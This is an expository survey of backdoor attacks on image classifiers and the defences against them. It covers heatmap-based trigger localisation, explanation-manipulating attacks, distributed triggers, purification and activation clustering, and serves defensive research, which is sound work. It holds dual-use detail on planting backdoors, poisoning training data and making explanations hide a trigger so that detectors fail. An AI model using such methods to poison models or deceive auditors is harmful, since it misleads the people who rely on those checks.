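*Towards Faithful XAI Evaluation via Generalization-Limited Backdoor Watermark* (Ya, Li and colleagues, 2024) identifies three problems with this way of scoring heatmaps. Lin and colleagues ignored the sign of the gradients for some methods but not others. They used one fixed threshold to decide which pixels counted as salient, although the same threshold can select a few pixels in one heatmap and half the image in another. They also scored the rectangle around the salient pixels instead of the pixels themselves, so one stray speck far from the trigger could greatly enlarge the scored area.

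Ya and colleagues instead took the highest-scoring pixels, as many as the trigger contains, and compared them directly with the trigger. They tested both scoring methods on small images, using a ResNet-18 with 5% of the whole training set poisoned. For a square trigger in the corner of CIFAR-10 photographs, LIME's overlap was 0.002 under the old scoring and 0.979 under the new. Occlusion's overlap rose from 0.437 to 0.885, and Grad-CAM's was close to zero under both.

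Grad-CAM's coarse grid may explain its score. A highlighted region whose peak is slightly off-centre can completely miss a trigger only a few pixels wide. The map can still be useful, since Februus removed triggers from CIFAR-10 photographs by cutting out a larger region around the hot spot. But a defender who needs the exact outline of a small sticker is better off with another method.

The network may not have learned exactly the trigger the attacker planted. A network trained on a square sticker may respond to only one corner of it. A heatmap that highlights only that corner is then correct but overlaps little with the full sticker. Ya and colleagues searched for other patterns that would activate the same backdoors and found many, some far from the original trigger's position. With these patterns as the triggers, LIME no longer scored best. Its overlap on one CIFAR-10 pattern was 0.198,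 compared with 0.545 for occlusion.

To get a fairer test, the researchers trained networks to respond only to the original trigger. During training, they repeatedly searched for the most effective alternative trigger and trained the network to ignore it. LIME then ranked first on both photographs and traffic signs, followed by occlusion and feature ablation. This training reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.7% to 78.3%, which matters little for a network used only to test heatmaps.

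Methods that hide parts of the image seem to locate small stickers better than gradient-based methods do, although the scores depend heavily on the set-up. *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2024) identifies two further choices that can distort such comparisons: how the tester post-processes the heatmap and which model output the heatmap explains.

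### Heatmaps manipulated by the trainer

Nobody was trying to manipulate the heatmap in these tests, but *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* describes attackers who do. They control training, so they can teach the network to give triggered images the target label and to produce a heatmap of their choice for them. The heatmap can show a fixed shape or a meaningless pattern. In the most deceptive version, it looks the way it would if the trigger weren't there.

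The researchers demonstrated this on CIFAR-10 with a small square as the trigger. When they added the square to a picture of a dog, the network labelled it "automobile". Grad-CAM highlighted the square when the network had an ordinary backdoor, but with the manipulated network it highlighted the dog's head, as it would for a normal picture of a dog. The manipulated network had an ASR of 100% and a clean accuracy of 91.2%, compared with 91.9% for the network before the attack.

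This defeats SentiNet as soon as it uses the heatmap. The overlap between SentiNet's mask and the trigger was 0.653 for an ordinary backdoor and almost zero for the manipulated networks. SentiNet then cuts out the dog's head and pastes it onto other pictures. The network classifies few of these as automobiles, so SentiNet treats the input as clean. Its detection accuracy against these attacks was 66.4%, which probably overstates how well it would work in practice, because the researchers trained their classifier on labelled triggered images, and a real defender doesn't have those.

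The method also worked on data other than images. In a test on Android apps, malicious apps containing the trigger were always classified as harmless. The ten features ranked most relevant to each verdict matched the attacker's chosen list of harmless features almost perfectly. An analyst who read the explanation to check the verdict would have found apparent support for it.

These results don't contradict SentiNet's tests, in which the attacker could change a patch's pixels but not the network's weights, so hiding a patch from the saliency map also made its attack less effective. A malicious trainer can change the weights. Correct labels on the training images constrain the network's final scores, but the gradients and intermediate activations that Grad-CAM uses to compute its map can still vary a good deal.

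The malicious trainer in the Februus tests did worse, perhaps because it is easier to train a network to produce a normal-looking heatmap than a blank one. To produce a normal-looking heatmap, the network can keep its existing responses to the dog.

A heatmap with no suspicious hot spot is weak evidence that an image is clean, unless the defender trusts whoever trained the model. A hot spot on a sticker is still worth investigating.

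### Checks a defender can run

Before relying on a heatmap, a defender can repeat the planted-trigger experiment on a small scale. The defender trains a network of the same type as the suspect one, using a known sticker as the trigger, then draws heatmaps for stickered images and measures how often they highlight the sticker. The defender should vary the sticker's size and position, because the results for VGG-16 changed considerably between a 20-pixel and a 40-pixel square.

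Using the same type of network matters because good results on one type may not hold for another. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 explanation methods on eight networks without backdoors. Some were convolutional, and others were vision transformers, which split an image into patches and learn which patches to relate to one another. The methods' rankings on convolutional networks did not reliably hold for transformers. Grad-CAM and a close variant scored well on convolutional networks when the test used boxes around objects, but a stricter test with exact outlines showed that they scored well largely because the box test was too easy.

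A successful planted-trigger test shows that the heatmap can find a sticker in this type of network. It doesn't rule out tampering by the supplier with the suspect model's heatmaps, because the tampering changes the heatmaps of images with the attacker's trigger and leaves Grad-CAM maps of clean images nearly unchanged.

A defender can check for manipulation by comparing a Grad-CAM map with an occlusion map of the same image. *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* found that an attack fitted to one explanation method generally didn't fool the others, though attacks carried over to some extent between Grad-CAM and a method that passes relevance scores back through the network. The researchers didn't test occlusion, which should be harder to fool because covering the whole sticker removes the cause of the target label, whatever the gradients are. But an attacker could use two stickers,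 either of which is enough to trigger the target label, so that covering only one leaves the label unchanged. The researchers also expect that an attacker could train a network to fool several explanation methods at once, but they left testing this to future work.

Disagreement between two heatmaps doesn't prove manipulation. On ResNet-50 with the smallest corner trigger, the seven methods tested by Lin and colleagues had overlaps ranging from 0.16 to 0.62, although nobody had manipulated those networks. The defender therefore needs to know how much the methods normally disagree on a trusted network of the same type. Comparisons can also be slow. Feature ablation took more than 75 seconds per image on VGG-16, so comparisons like this are better suited to auditing a few suspicious images than to checking every frame from a car's camera.

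The defender can also repaint the highlighted region and classify the image again. In the dog example, repainting the head would leave the square in place, and the label would probably remain "automobile", which would suggest that the heatmap had missed the real cause. But Februus is designed to remove so little that most clean images keep their labels, so an unchanged label at that size isn't evidence of a miss. The defender would have to enlarge the region until clean images usually lose their labels, and then look for images that keep theirs. If the label does change, the region affected the classification, but it may have contained an ordinary object and not a trigger.

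Another check is to replace the network's weights with random numbers and redraw the heatmap. The randomised network no longer contains the backdoor, so a heatmap that still highlights the sticker is responding to something else, such as the sticker's sharp edges. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, explain why guided backpropagation and several related methods tend to fail this check. They show mathematically that, in a simple random network with enough filters, these methods approximately reproduce the input image. On VGG-16 with the smallest corner trigger, guided backpropagation had the highest overlap of the seven methods, at 0.66, but some of that may have come from the outline of the square.

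Zheng and colleagues also question how much a test with planted stickers can show about a heatmap method. They turned heatmaps of triggered images back into images and fed them to the backdoored network, to see whether the highlighted information was enough to reproduce its decision. It was enough for stickers, whether they stayed in one place or moved around. But the decision changed considerably for a trigger that differed from image to image and for one that slightly warped the whole picture, even though the heatmaps had highlighted the trigger. Those triggers work only in combination with the rest of the image, so finding every planted sticker shows that a heatmap method works on only one kind of trigger.

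## Triggers spread over the whole image, and why locating them fails

SentiNet and Februus can deal with a sticker because it is small, sits in one place, and still works when cut out and pasted onto another picture. An attacker can choose a trigger that lacks one or more of these properties. Many such triggers are also hard for a person to see, but that is a separate property.

### Which assumptions each trigger breaks

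| Trigger | What it does to the image | Small? | In one place? | Works when pasted elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker | Covers a patch | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Blended overlay | Mixes in a second picture | No | No | Only with the picture underneath |
| Sinusoidal signal | Adds faint, regular stripes | No | No | Only with the picture underneath |
| Reflection | Adds a ghostly scene, as in a window | Usually not | Usually not | Only with the picture underneath |
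| Warping | Shifts pixels slightly | No | No | There is no separate pattern to cut out |
| Colour quantisation | Rounds colours to fewer levels | No | No | There is no separate pattern to cut out |
| Per-image trigger | Adds a different pattern to each image | Sometimes | Sometimes | No |

Blending uses the same stamping formula as a sticker, but the mask M has the same value α, somewhere between 0 and 1, at every pixel:

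x' = (1 − α)·x + α·Δ

Each pixel changes by α(Δ − x). With α = 0.1, no pixel can change by more than a tenth of the full brightness range. But nearly every pixel changes a little, so the trigger has no outline to find.

Sinusoidal and reflection triggers also add a second image to the original. Abbasi and colleagues call reflections natural triggers because they imitate an effect found in real photographs. An inspector who notices one may not find it suspicious.

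A warping trigger moves the image's existing pixels without adding a pattern. WaNet, the best-known version, moves them short distances according to a fixed random field. *SoK* (Abad, Tajalli et al., 2023) describes how the attacker also trains the network on correctly labelled images bent by a disturbed version of the warp. The network therefore learns to respond to one particular warp, and a defender probably can't set off the backdoor by bending images in some other way.

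BppAttack, from 2022, uses colour quantisation, so the change at each pixel depends on its original value. For instance, rounding brightness to the nearest multiple of 10 turns 123 into 120 and 87 into 90.

Per-image triggers mainly break the assumption that a trigger still works when pasted onto another image. In an input-aware attack, a second network generates a new pattern for each image, and a pattern made for one image doesn't work on another. Another attack, SSBA, uses an encoder network to hide a short string of text in the image, which alters each image differently. A defender might locate such a trigger perfectly, paste it onto 100 other images, and see no effect.

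### How little poison a faint overlay needs

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, introduced blended triggers in tests on face recognition. They blended a pattern of random pixels into 115 photographs of faces, labelled them all as one target person and added them to a training set of about 600,000 images, so roughly 0.02% of the set was poisoned. The trained network assigned 97.43% of triggered test images to the target. Its accuracy on clean images was 97.82%, compared with 97.83% for a network trained without poison.

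The overlay was faint in the training images but much stronger in the test images that gave 97.43%. When it was equally faint in both, 115 poisoned samples gave an ASR of 53.74%, and it took 1,154 to reach 93.15%. Someone checking the training data could easily miss this trigger, but it would be easier to spot in the deployed system's camera feed.

The researchers also tried a Hello Kitty cartoon. At the strength they used for the random pattern in training, the cartoon was clearly visible, like a watermark, while the random pattern was hard to notice. But the network could learn the cartoon from an overlay a tenth as strong. With 115 samples that faint, the ASR was 83.00%, again with a stronger overlay at test time. It's therefore hard to say which pattern is stealthier. The researchers also judged visibility by their own impressions, rather than by testing how often inspectors notice the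 patterns.

### What happens to the heatmap

In the earlier Grad-CAM example, the first filter's map had a single 4 where the sticker was, and the second filter responded to the stop sign's lettering. Suppose the attacker uses an overlay instead of a sticker, and the first filter responds weakly everywhere:

A¹ = [[1, 1], [1, 1]] and A² = [[3, 1], [1, 0]]

With the same weights as before, 0.5 and −0.2, the sums are

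- top left: 0.5·1 − 0.2·3 = −0.1
- top right: 0.5·1 − 0.2·1 = 0.3
- bottom left: 0.5·1 − 0.2·1 = 0.3
- bottom right: 0.5·1 − 0.2·0 = 0.5

ReLU sets the negative value to zero, which gives the heatmap [[0, 0.3], [0.3, 0.5]].

The first feature map still adds up to 4, so in a network that averages each feature map to compute its scores, the overlay raises the speed-limit score by as much as the sticker did. But the heatmap is much flatter. Its peak has fallen from 2 to 0.5, and the cut-off, set at 15% of the peak, has fallen from 0.3 to 0.075, so three of the four cells end up in the mask. On an image of 32 by 32 pixels, that is 768 of the 1,024 pixels. The fourth cell contains just as much of the overlay and is left out only because the lettering there counts against "speed limit".

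If SentiNet pasted this region onto 100 clean test images, the model might label 90 of them "speed limit". With a small sticker, that would be strong evidence of a trigger, but this region covers three quarters of each test image, and a piece that size from a clean photograph might change as many labels. SentiNet's random-noise control also hides three quarters of each image, so the model's confidence might fall to 0.3, as it would with a large harmless region, and the control could no longer distinguish a trigger from an obstruction.

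Februus has a similar problem. If it removes a small region, most of the overlay stays in the image. If it removes all three cells, the repainting network has to reconstruct a stop sign from the remaining quarter, which still contains the overlay.

### Measured failures

*Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain* (2021) tested Februus against a trigger spread over the whole image. An image can be represented as a sum of wave patterns of different frequencies. The attack slightly strengthens a few of these waves. Each one spans a whole block of the image, so the change reaches almost every pixel. On CIFAR-10, Februus lowered ASR only from 99.55% to 76.73%, while clean accuracy fell from 86.42% to 10.60%. On German traffic signs, ASR fell from 88.62% to 72.82% and clean accuracy from 97.56% to 22.15%.

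The paper attributes the loss of accuracy to the size of the removed regions, which the repainting network could not restore properly. This can't be the full explanation. Clean images contain no trigger, and Doan and colleagues had chosen the region size for each task so that clean images lost less than two points of accuracy, whereas this test used the default settings. CIFAR-10 also has ten classes, so a network that gave nearly every repainted image the target label would score about 10% on clean images and have a high ASR. Februus was clearly useless in this set-up, but the results don't show how much of its failure was due to the trigger.

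A newer comparison, in *SemPurify* (Yu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026), is easier to interpret. It tested BDMAE. Like Februus, BDMAE looks for suspicious regions and repaints them, but it does so with a masked autoencoder, a network trained to fill in missing parts of images. The attacker had poisoned 5% of the whole training set, and without a defence every attack in this table had an ASR of at least 84%. The table shows the ASR, in percent, after BDMAE had repaired the images.

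| Trigger | CIFAR-10 | German traffic signs | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.66 | 0.30 | 1.64 |
| Blended noise | 30.51 | 17.67 | 57.03 |
| Blended cartoon | 97.00 | 98.20 | 0.68 |
| Warping | 57.27 | 14.64 | 98.4 |

BDMAE removed the patches almost completely but did far worse on nearly every other trigger. The exception was the cartoon on Imagenette, but only 42.71% of those repaired images got their correct label back, so BDMAE seems to have destroyed much of the picture along with the cartoon. Bad repainting doesn't explain the difference, because clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed within about two points throughout. BDMAE changed warped images very little. They scored 0.99 for similarity before and after repair, on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with 0.93 for images with a patch.

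Heatmaps of images with these triggers look unremarkable. In the examples from *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain*, Grad-CAM highlighted much the same areas with and without the trigger, though the highlighted area was usually somewhat larger with it. *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (2021) shows the same for two images and reasonably infers that Februus would fail, but does not measure this.

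Some defences don't use a heatmap but still rely on the trigger having one of a sticker's properties. Neural Cleanse looks for a small trigger, and its anomaly index for the frequency trigger was 1.85 on CIFAR-10 and 1.62 on traffic signs, both below the cut-off of 2. STRIP blends each input with clean images and flags it if the label hardly ever changes, which works only if the trigger survives the blending. It let through 77.40% of triggered CIFAR-10 images and 98.00% of triggered traffic signs, probably because blending two pictures also changes their frequencies. The researchers tested their own version of STRIP, so the original might have done somewhat better.

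### Hard to see is not the same as hard to locate

Researchers often measure how visible a trigger is by its peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR:

PSNR = 10·log₁₀(255² / MSE)

MSE is the average squared change per pixel, so a higher PSNR means a fainter trigger. On CIFAR-10, the frequency trigger had a PSNR of 40.9, a typical change of about 2 brightness levels out of 255. A white square in the corner had a PSNR of 23.8 (about 16 levels), and a sinusoidal signal had a PSNR of 25.2 (about 14 levels).

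The square and the stripes have nearly the same PSNR, although the square is a bright spot and the stripes cover the whole image. PSNR averages over all pixels, so it doesn't show where the change is. The input-aware trigger had the lowest PSNR in the comparison, 13.2 dB, which is a root-mean-square change of about 56 levels. It was the most conspicuous trigger by this measure, but a defender still couldn't reuse it on other images.

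Heatmaps can also miss plainly visible triggers, like the yellow square in the harvester photograph. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Backdoors in Visual Prompt Learning*, studied visual prompts, frames of learned pixels that a user adds around every image to adapt an existing model to a new task. They hid a backdoor in the frame and used a small black-and-white patch as the trigger. SentiNet missed 0% to 8.3% of triggered images on three of the models, but 35.2% on CLIP, a model trained on pictures and text. In every CLIP case it missed, Grad-CAM had failed to locate the patch accurately.

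The same researchers weakened the attack on one of the other models until it worked on only 61.56% of images. SentiNet then missed 37.10%, although it had missed none before. An attacker who accepts a less reliable trigger can therefore get past the pasting test with an ordinary visible patch.

Faint triggers can also be confined to one place, however. Chen and colleagues blended sunglasses faintly into training photographs, then put the same sunglasses on test faces at full strength. With 57 poisoned samples, the attack success rate was over 90%. An inspector might well overlook the glasses in the training set, but at test time they are plainly visible around the eyes, and are the kind of object SentiNet is designed to find.

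### Searching the frequencies

A trigger spread over the whole image may still be detectable from the image's frequencies. Most photographs change gradually from one pixel to the next, so they contain little high-frequency content, and many triggers add more. *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (2021) used this to detect triggered images without knowing which attack had produced them, with an average detection rate of 98.50%. But the paper also constructs triggers that avoid high frequencies.

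The frequency attack described above also evaded a simpler version of this defence. The researchers converted the training images to frequencies and ranked them with three standard outlier detectors. With 5% of the images poisoned, about 5% to 6% of the top-ranked images were poisoned, hardly better than picking at random.

A defender can try to blur away a trigger that changes quickly from pixel to pixel, instead of detecting it. Suppose a trigger changes a row of four pixels from a brightness of 100 each to 105, 95, 105 and 95. Averaging neighbouring pixels brings them back to 100 and removes the trigger. But averaging also blurs real edges, turning neighbouring pixels of 100 and 200 into 150. This loss of detail matters a good deal in small pictures, where an object may be only a few pixels wide.

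On CIFAR-10, the smallest Gaussian blur lowered the attack success rate (ASR) to 26.38%, but it also lowered clean accuracy from 87.12% to 69.72%. The paper describes a fundamental trade-off between accuracy and robustness, which seems a bit strong given its results for BM3D, a denoising method designed to preserve edges. BM3D brought the ASR below 20% and lowered accuracy by less than five points. Many users would consider that loss too large, but the trade-off clearly depends on how well the filter removes the trigger while keeping image detail.

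### Purifying every input

In purification, the defender damages every input slightly, for instance by blurring it, and then restores the lost detail with a diffusion model, a generative model that has learned to turn noise into plausible images step by step. The defender doesn't have to find the trigger, because the whole image goes through this process.

ZIP is an example of this approach. SemPurify, by Yu and colleagues, gives the restoration step more information about the original picture. Before blurring, a separate tagging model lists words for the picture, such as "clock" and "church", and produces a vector that records finer detail. A text-to-image model then uses both to restore the blurred picture. The defender needs no clean data or access to the classifier's internals, but has to trust the tagging model.

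The table gives results for CIFAR-10 in percent. "Correct" is the share of triggered images that got their true label after purification.

| Trigger | ZIP: ASR | ZIP: correct | SemPurify: ASR | SemPurify: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.90 | 82.13 | 0.90 | 86.18 |
| Blended noise | 1.60 | 58.14 | 1.17 | 82.84 |
| Blended cartoon | 1.23 | 75.82 | 2.37 | 83.16 |
| Warping | 9.12 | 55.79 | 1.41 | 82.08 |

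Both did much better than BDMAE on the distributed triggers, and SemPurify usually recovered the right label too. It did worse on traffic signs, where purification reduced the clean accuracy of the network with the warping backdoor from 98.13% to 81.64%. Purification also took about half a second per image on a data-centre graphics card, roughly five times the limit that Doan and colleagues cite for self-driving cars.

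Restoring more detail also restores more of the trigger. With the blended cartoon on Imagenette, using the tags alone left an ASR of 0.31%, but only 60.22% of triggered images got their correct label. Adding the detail vector raised the share of correct labels to 77.65%, but it also raised the ASR to 6.11%, presumably because the vector comes from the triggered image and carries some of the cartoon.

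Other purifiers fail on some attacks. DataElixir first detects which images need purifying and purifies only those. On Imagenette, the blended-noise attack still had an ASR of 96.66% after purification. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) tested DataElixir against a clean-label attack on three datasets. The ASR fell from 98.27% to 78.28%, from 72.44% to 51.20%, and from 97.56% to 81.50%.

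Results for the same purifier can differ widely between research groups. On ten-class subsets of ImageNet, Yu and colleagues measured an ASR of 4.58% for a blended trigger after ZIP, while Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy measured 88.12%. They probably used different overlays, which suggests that results for one blended trigger are a poor guide to results for another. The SemPurify tests used only attacks from earlier work, so an attacker who designs a trigger to survive blurring and restoration might do considerably better.

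### Looking for pixels that vary too little

A defender who has the training set can compare the poisoned images with one another. A fixed trigger puts the same pattern on the same pixels every time, so those pixels should vary less from image to image than the rest. *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (Aseervatham, Kerzazi and Bennani, 2025) uses this difference.

The stamping formula gives the size of the effect. Since Δ is the same in every poisoned image, it adds nothing to the variance, and

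Var(x') = (1 − α)²·Var(x)

Suppose a pixel has brightness 100 in one image and 200 in another, so its variance is 2,500. An opaque sticker over the pixel reduces the variance to zero. Blending in a pattern of brightness 240 with α = 0.5 gives values of 170 and 220, and the variance drops to 625, a quarter of the original. With α = 0.1, the values are 114 and 204, and the variance is 2,025, still 81% of the original.

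The full procedure has seven steps:

1. Train a very simple network, which should learn the trigger more easily than it learns the real classes. In each class, take the 20 images it classifies correctly with the most confidence as suspects.
2. Find the pixel that most affects the network's decisions on the suspects. If its influence on them differs significantly from its influence on the class's least confident images, treat the class as possibly poisoned.
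3. Keep the pixels that have both a strong influence and a low variance among the suspects. Their average values form a candidate trigger.
4. Stamp the candidate onto images from other classes, and discard it if the network doesn't assign them to the suspect class.
5. Train a small detector to recognise the candidate at various strengths.
6. Run the detector on the training set and flag the poisoned images.
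7. Train a clean model.

Aseervatham and colleagues poisoned 10% of the whole training set and measured detection with the F1 score, which is high only if the method flags most of the poisoned images and few clean ones. With a single target class, the average F1 score on CIFAR-10 was 98.68% for triggers at 50% opacity and 93.34% at 10%. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the scores were 98.05% and 83.12%. When every class was a target, the scores at 10% opacity fell to 56.16% on CIFAR-10 and zero on Tiny ImageNet.

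The single-target results are good evidence that a defender can locate a trigger even when it is very faint. They are weaker evidence about overlays, because only one of the six triggers spanned the image. Four of the others were 3 by 3 pixels, and one was a small cartoon. The method detected the image-wide trigger almost perfectly at full opacity, when it was easy to see, but the published scores for the faint versions are averages over all six triggers.

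The method is also likely to struggle with a uniform overlay. It rescales the variances within the image so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If α is the same everywhere, blending multiplies every variance by the same factor, and the rescaling cancels it out. The variance map of the poisoned images then looks the same as it would without the overlay, so each pixel's influence is the only clue left. Warps and per-image triggers are even harder to locate, because they don't put a fixed pattern on fixed pixels. Aseervatham and colleagues limit their claims to fixed triggers, which they consider the most realistic threat because an attacker needs so little to use them.

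### Repainting region by region

In *Beyond Small Patches*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested TRIM, their region-by-region repainting defence, on a wider range of triggers than was used to test SentiNet or Februus. One trigger consisted of several separate pieces, and TRIM reduced its ASR on CIFAR-10 from 88.21% to 2.03%. Removing even some of the pieces can weaken the trigger enough to change the label, so TRIM can work on a scattered trigger as long as each piece is small.

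TRIM did worst on input-aware triggers, reducing the attack success rate from 98.12% to 16.34%. These triggers differ from image to image, so they rarely match any that TRIM has stored.

For blended triggers, the ASR fell from 100% to 6.13% on CIFAR-10, but the caption of that comparison gives the trigger size as 3 by 3 pixels. If that size applies to the blended triggers too, they were faint patches, and the result has little bearing on triggers that cover the whole image.

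TRIM's design also makes a whole-image overlay difficult to remove. By default it ignores regions larger than a quarter of the image, and on small images it fills each hole from the neighbouring pixels, which also contain the overlay. Repainting more of the image doesn't help. In a test with a physical patch, increasing the share of candidate regions that TRIM could repaint from 0.15 to 0.75 lowered clean accuracy from 78.5% to 37.4% and raised the ASR from 3.6% to 12.4%.

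## Finding poisoned training samples by clustering activations

A defender who has the training set can look for poisoned samples without knowing what the trigger looks like or where it is. In 2018, Chen and colleagues proposed activation clustering, which does this using the network's activations. They argued that a clean speed-limit sign and a stickered stop sign get the same label for different reasons. If this difference appears in the last hidden layer's activations, the samples labelled "speed limit" should form two groups there, one clean and one poisoned.

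A backdoored network must also tell ordinary stop signs from ordinary speed-limit signs, so it must separate them in feature space. A stickered stop sign looks mostly like a stop sign, so its activations should lie near those of stop signs and away from those of the clean samples that share its label. Chen and colleagues looked for this pattern in the MNIST handwritten digits. They merged 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with altered 4s, 5s and 6s. In a plot of the activations, the poisoned digits lay close to the genuine 4s, 5s and 6s. The 7s, 8s and 9s were much less separated from one another, probably because training never required the network to distinguish them.

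### From activations to two clusters

The procedure has six steps:

1. Train a network on the suspect data, poison included.
2. Run every training sample through the network and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
3. Sort these activations by label, so that each class can be examined separately.
4. Reduce each sample's activations to about ten numbers.
5. Split each class into two clusters.
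6. Decide whether either cluster is poison.

Step 4 is necessary because distances become less informative as the number of dimensions grows. With hundreds of activations per sample, a sample's near neighbours are hardly closer than its distant ones. Chen and colleagues used independent component analysis, which looks for a few directions along which the data vary independently. It worked better than principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variance. Reducing the activations to six or fourteen numbers gave about the same results as ten. On MNIST, detection improved when they used only the last hidden layer.

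For step 5 they used 2-means, a standard clustering algorithm. It starts with two provisional centres, assigns each sample to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its samples, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. *SCRUB-FL* (2026), a defence that runs activation clustering alongside another detector called spectral signatures, writes out the quantity that 2-means tries to minimise. In slightly simplified notation it is

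Σₖ Σⱼ ‖aⱼ − μₖ‖²

Here k is 1 or 2, μₖ is the centre of cluster k, and the inner sum runs over the samples aⱼ in that cluster. The formula adds up every sample's squared distance from the centre of its own cluster. It doesn't use triggers or labels, so 2-means separates the poisoned samples from the clean ones only if that split gives a smaller total than any other.

### How closely the clusters matched the poison

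Chen and colleagues first tested whether the two clusters matched the poisoned and clean samples. On MNIST, the trigger was a pattern of inverted pixels in the bottom-right corner, and they labelled each altered digit as the next one up, so every class was a target. With 10% of each class poisoned, clustering the activations sorted 99.97% of samples correctly. Clustering the raw pixels in the same way sorted only 58.6% correctly, with an F1 score of 15.8%, so the separation came mostly from what the network had learned about the images. Accuracy on raw pixels rose to 90.8% when 33% of each class was poisoned.

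The second dataset was LISA, a collection of American traffic signs filmed from a moving car. The researchers added an image of a Post-it note to stop signs and labelled them as speed limits. Clustering found every poisoned sign and flagged no clean ones, whether poisoned signs made up 15% or 33% of the speed-limit class.

They also tried the method on text, using a network that classifies Rotten Tomatoes film reviews as positive or negative. They added the signature "travelerthehorse" to the end of some positive reviews and labelled them negative. With 10% of the negative class poisoned, clustering again separated the poisoned reviews from the clean ones without error. One cluster contained 4,798 reviews and the other 479.

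Clustering worked well on two naturally diverse classes, which should be harder because 2-means might split them along their natural divisions and leave poison in both halves. In the merged class of 7s, 8s and 9s, it sorted at least 99.9% of samples correctly. The warning-sign class in LISA includes pedestrian crossings, merging lanes and traffic lights, among others. Chen and colleagues poisoned it with both stop signs and speed limits, and clustering separated the poison perfectly.

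These results are impressive, but the attacks poisoned a large share of the target class, at least 10% in every case and 30% in the detailed analysis of the warning signs. On LISA, Chen and colleagues couldn't get a backdoor to work with 10% or less of the class poisoned. Other attacks need much less. Tajalli and colleagues planted a fully reliable backdoor in CIFAR-10 with 150 poisoned images, only about 3% of the target class.

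A later test also poisoned a larger share of the target class than its stated rate suggests. *Backdoor Attacks Against Incremental Learners* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested activation clustering on a network that learned a series of tasks based on MNIST. The attack poisoned 5% of the training set for one task, or 3,000 images, and gave them all the same label. One of the two clusters for that label contained 2,896 poisoned images and 125 clean ones, so the method caught 96.5% of the poison. But an MNIST class has only about 6,000 clean images, so poison made up roughly a third of the target class.

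### Deciding whether a cluster is poison

2-means always returns two clusters, even for a class with no poisoned samples. The defender therefore needs a rule for deciding which clusters to remove, and Chen and colleagues proposed three.

The simplest way to identify a poisoned cluster is to compare the clusters' sizes. In experiments, 2-means put more than 99% of poisoned samples in a different cluster from the clean ones, so if 15% of a class is poisoned, the smaller cluster should contain about 15% of the class. Clean classes tended to split more evenly. The defender chooses the largest share of a class that an attacker could plausibly poison and flags any cluster smaller than that. TrojanVision's *training_filtering*, part of a software library for testing backdoor defences, sets this limit at 35% by default.

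A cruder version flags the smaller cluster whatever its size. This flags part of every class, including the clean ones, so it makes sense only when the defender already knows which class is the target. The version is available in *art.defences.detector.poison*, part of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, the open-source package in which Chen and colleagues released their method.

The second rule uses the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. For each sample, let a be its average distance to the other samples in its own cluster, and b its average distance to the samples in the other cluster. Its silhouette is

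s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A sample with a = 1 and b = 4 has a silhouette of (4 − 1)/4 = 0.75, so it fits its own cluster well. If a were 4 and b were 1, the silhouette would be −0.75, and the sample would probably belong in the other cluster. A class's score is the average silhouette of its samples. A high score suggests that the class consists of two groups, and the defender then treats the smaller group as poison, assuming the attacker has poisoned less than half of the class. Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15 if the defender has no trusted data for setting one. This is low, since statisticians usually consider even 0.25 a sign of weak clustering.

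Under the third rule, exclusionary reclassification, the defender removes one cluster, trains a new network on everything else, and uses it to classify the removed samples. The new network should mostly give clean samples their training label, but it should give poisoned samples the label of their source class because it never learned the trigger. The defender treats the cluster as poisoned if the score l/p is below 1, where l is the number of removed samples that get their training label and p is the number that get the most common other label.

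Suppose the defender removes 200 images labelled "speed limit", and the new network classifies 180 of them as stop signs and 10 as speed limits. The score is 10/180, or about 0.06, so the cluster is almost certainly poison. The defender also learns that the source class is "stop". If the network had classified 150 as speed limits and 20 as stop signs, the score would be 7.5 and the cluster would pass.

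Chen and colleagues compared the rules on ten classes, each in a poisoned and a clean version. The table shows seven of them.

| Class | Smaller cluster: poisoned | Smaller cluster: clean | Silhouette: poisoned | Silhouette: clean | Reclassification: poisoned | Reclassification: clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 1 | 15% | 42% | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0 | 8.92 |
| Digit 2 | 15% | 43% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 8.35 |
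| Digit 4 | 15% | 30% | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0 | 15.47 |
| Digits 7, 8 and 9 | 15% | 30% | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 23.74 |
| Speed-limit signs | 15% | 37% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 3.54 |
| Warning signs | 29% | 45% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 | 5.83 |
| Negative reviews | 9% | 44% | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 315.5 |

Exclusionary reclassification worked best. Poisoned classes scored at most 0.13 and clean classes at least 3.54, so the threshold of 1 classified all ten classes correctly.

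The size rule was less reliable. A limit of 35% would have flagged two clean classes, digit 4 and the merged digits, whose smaller clusters each held 30% of the class's samples. The smaller cluster for the poisoned warning signs held 29%, so only a limit between 29% and 30% would have classified every class correctly.

No silhouette threshold could separate the poisoned classes from the clean ones. The poisoned digit 2 scored lower than three of the clean classes in the table, and the warning signs scored 0.09 both with and without poison. The warning signs' scores contradict Chen and colleagues' statement that poisoned classes consistently scored higher than the same classes without poison. Warning signs vary so much that even two clean ones may be far apart, which makes the distances within a cluster large compared with the distances between clusters. That would keep the score low even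 though 2-means had separated the poison perfectly.

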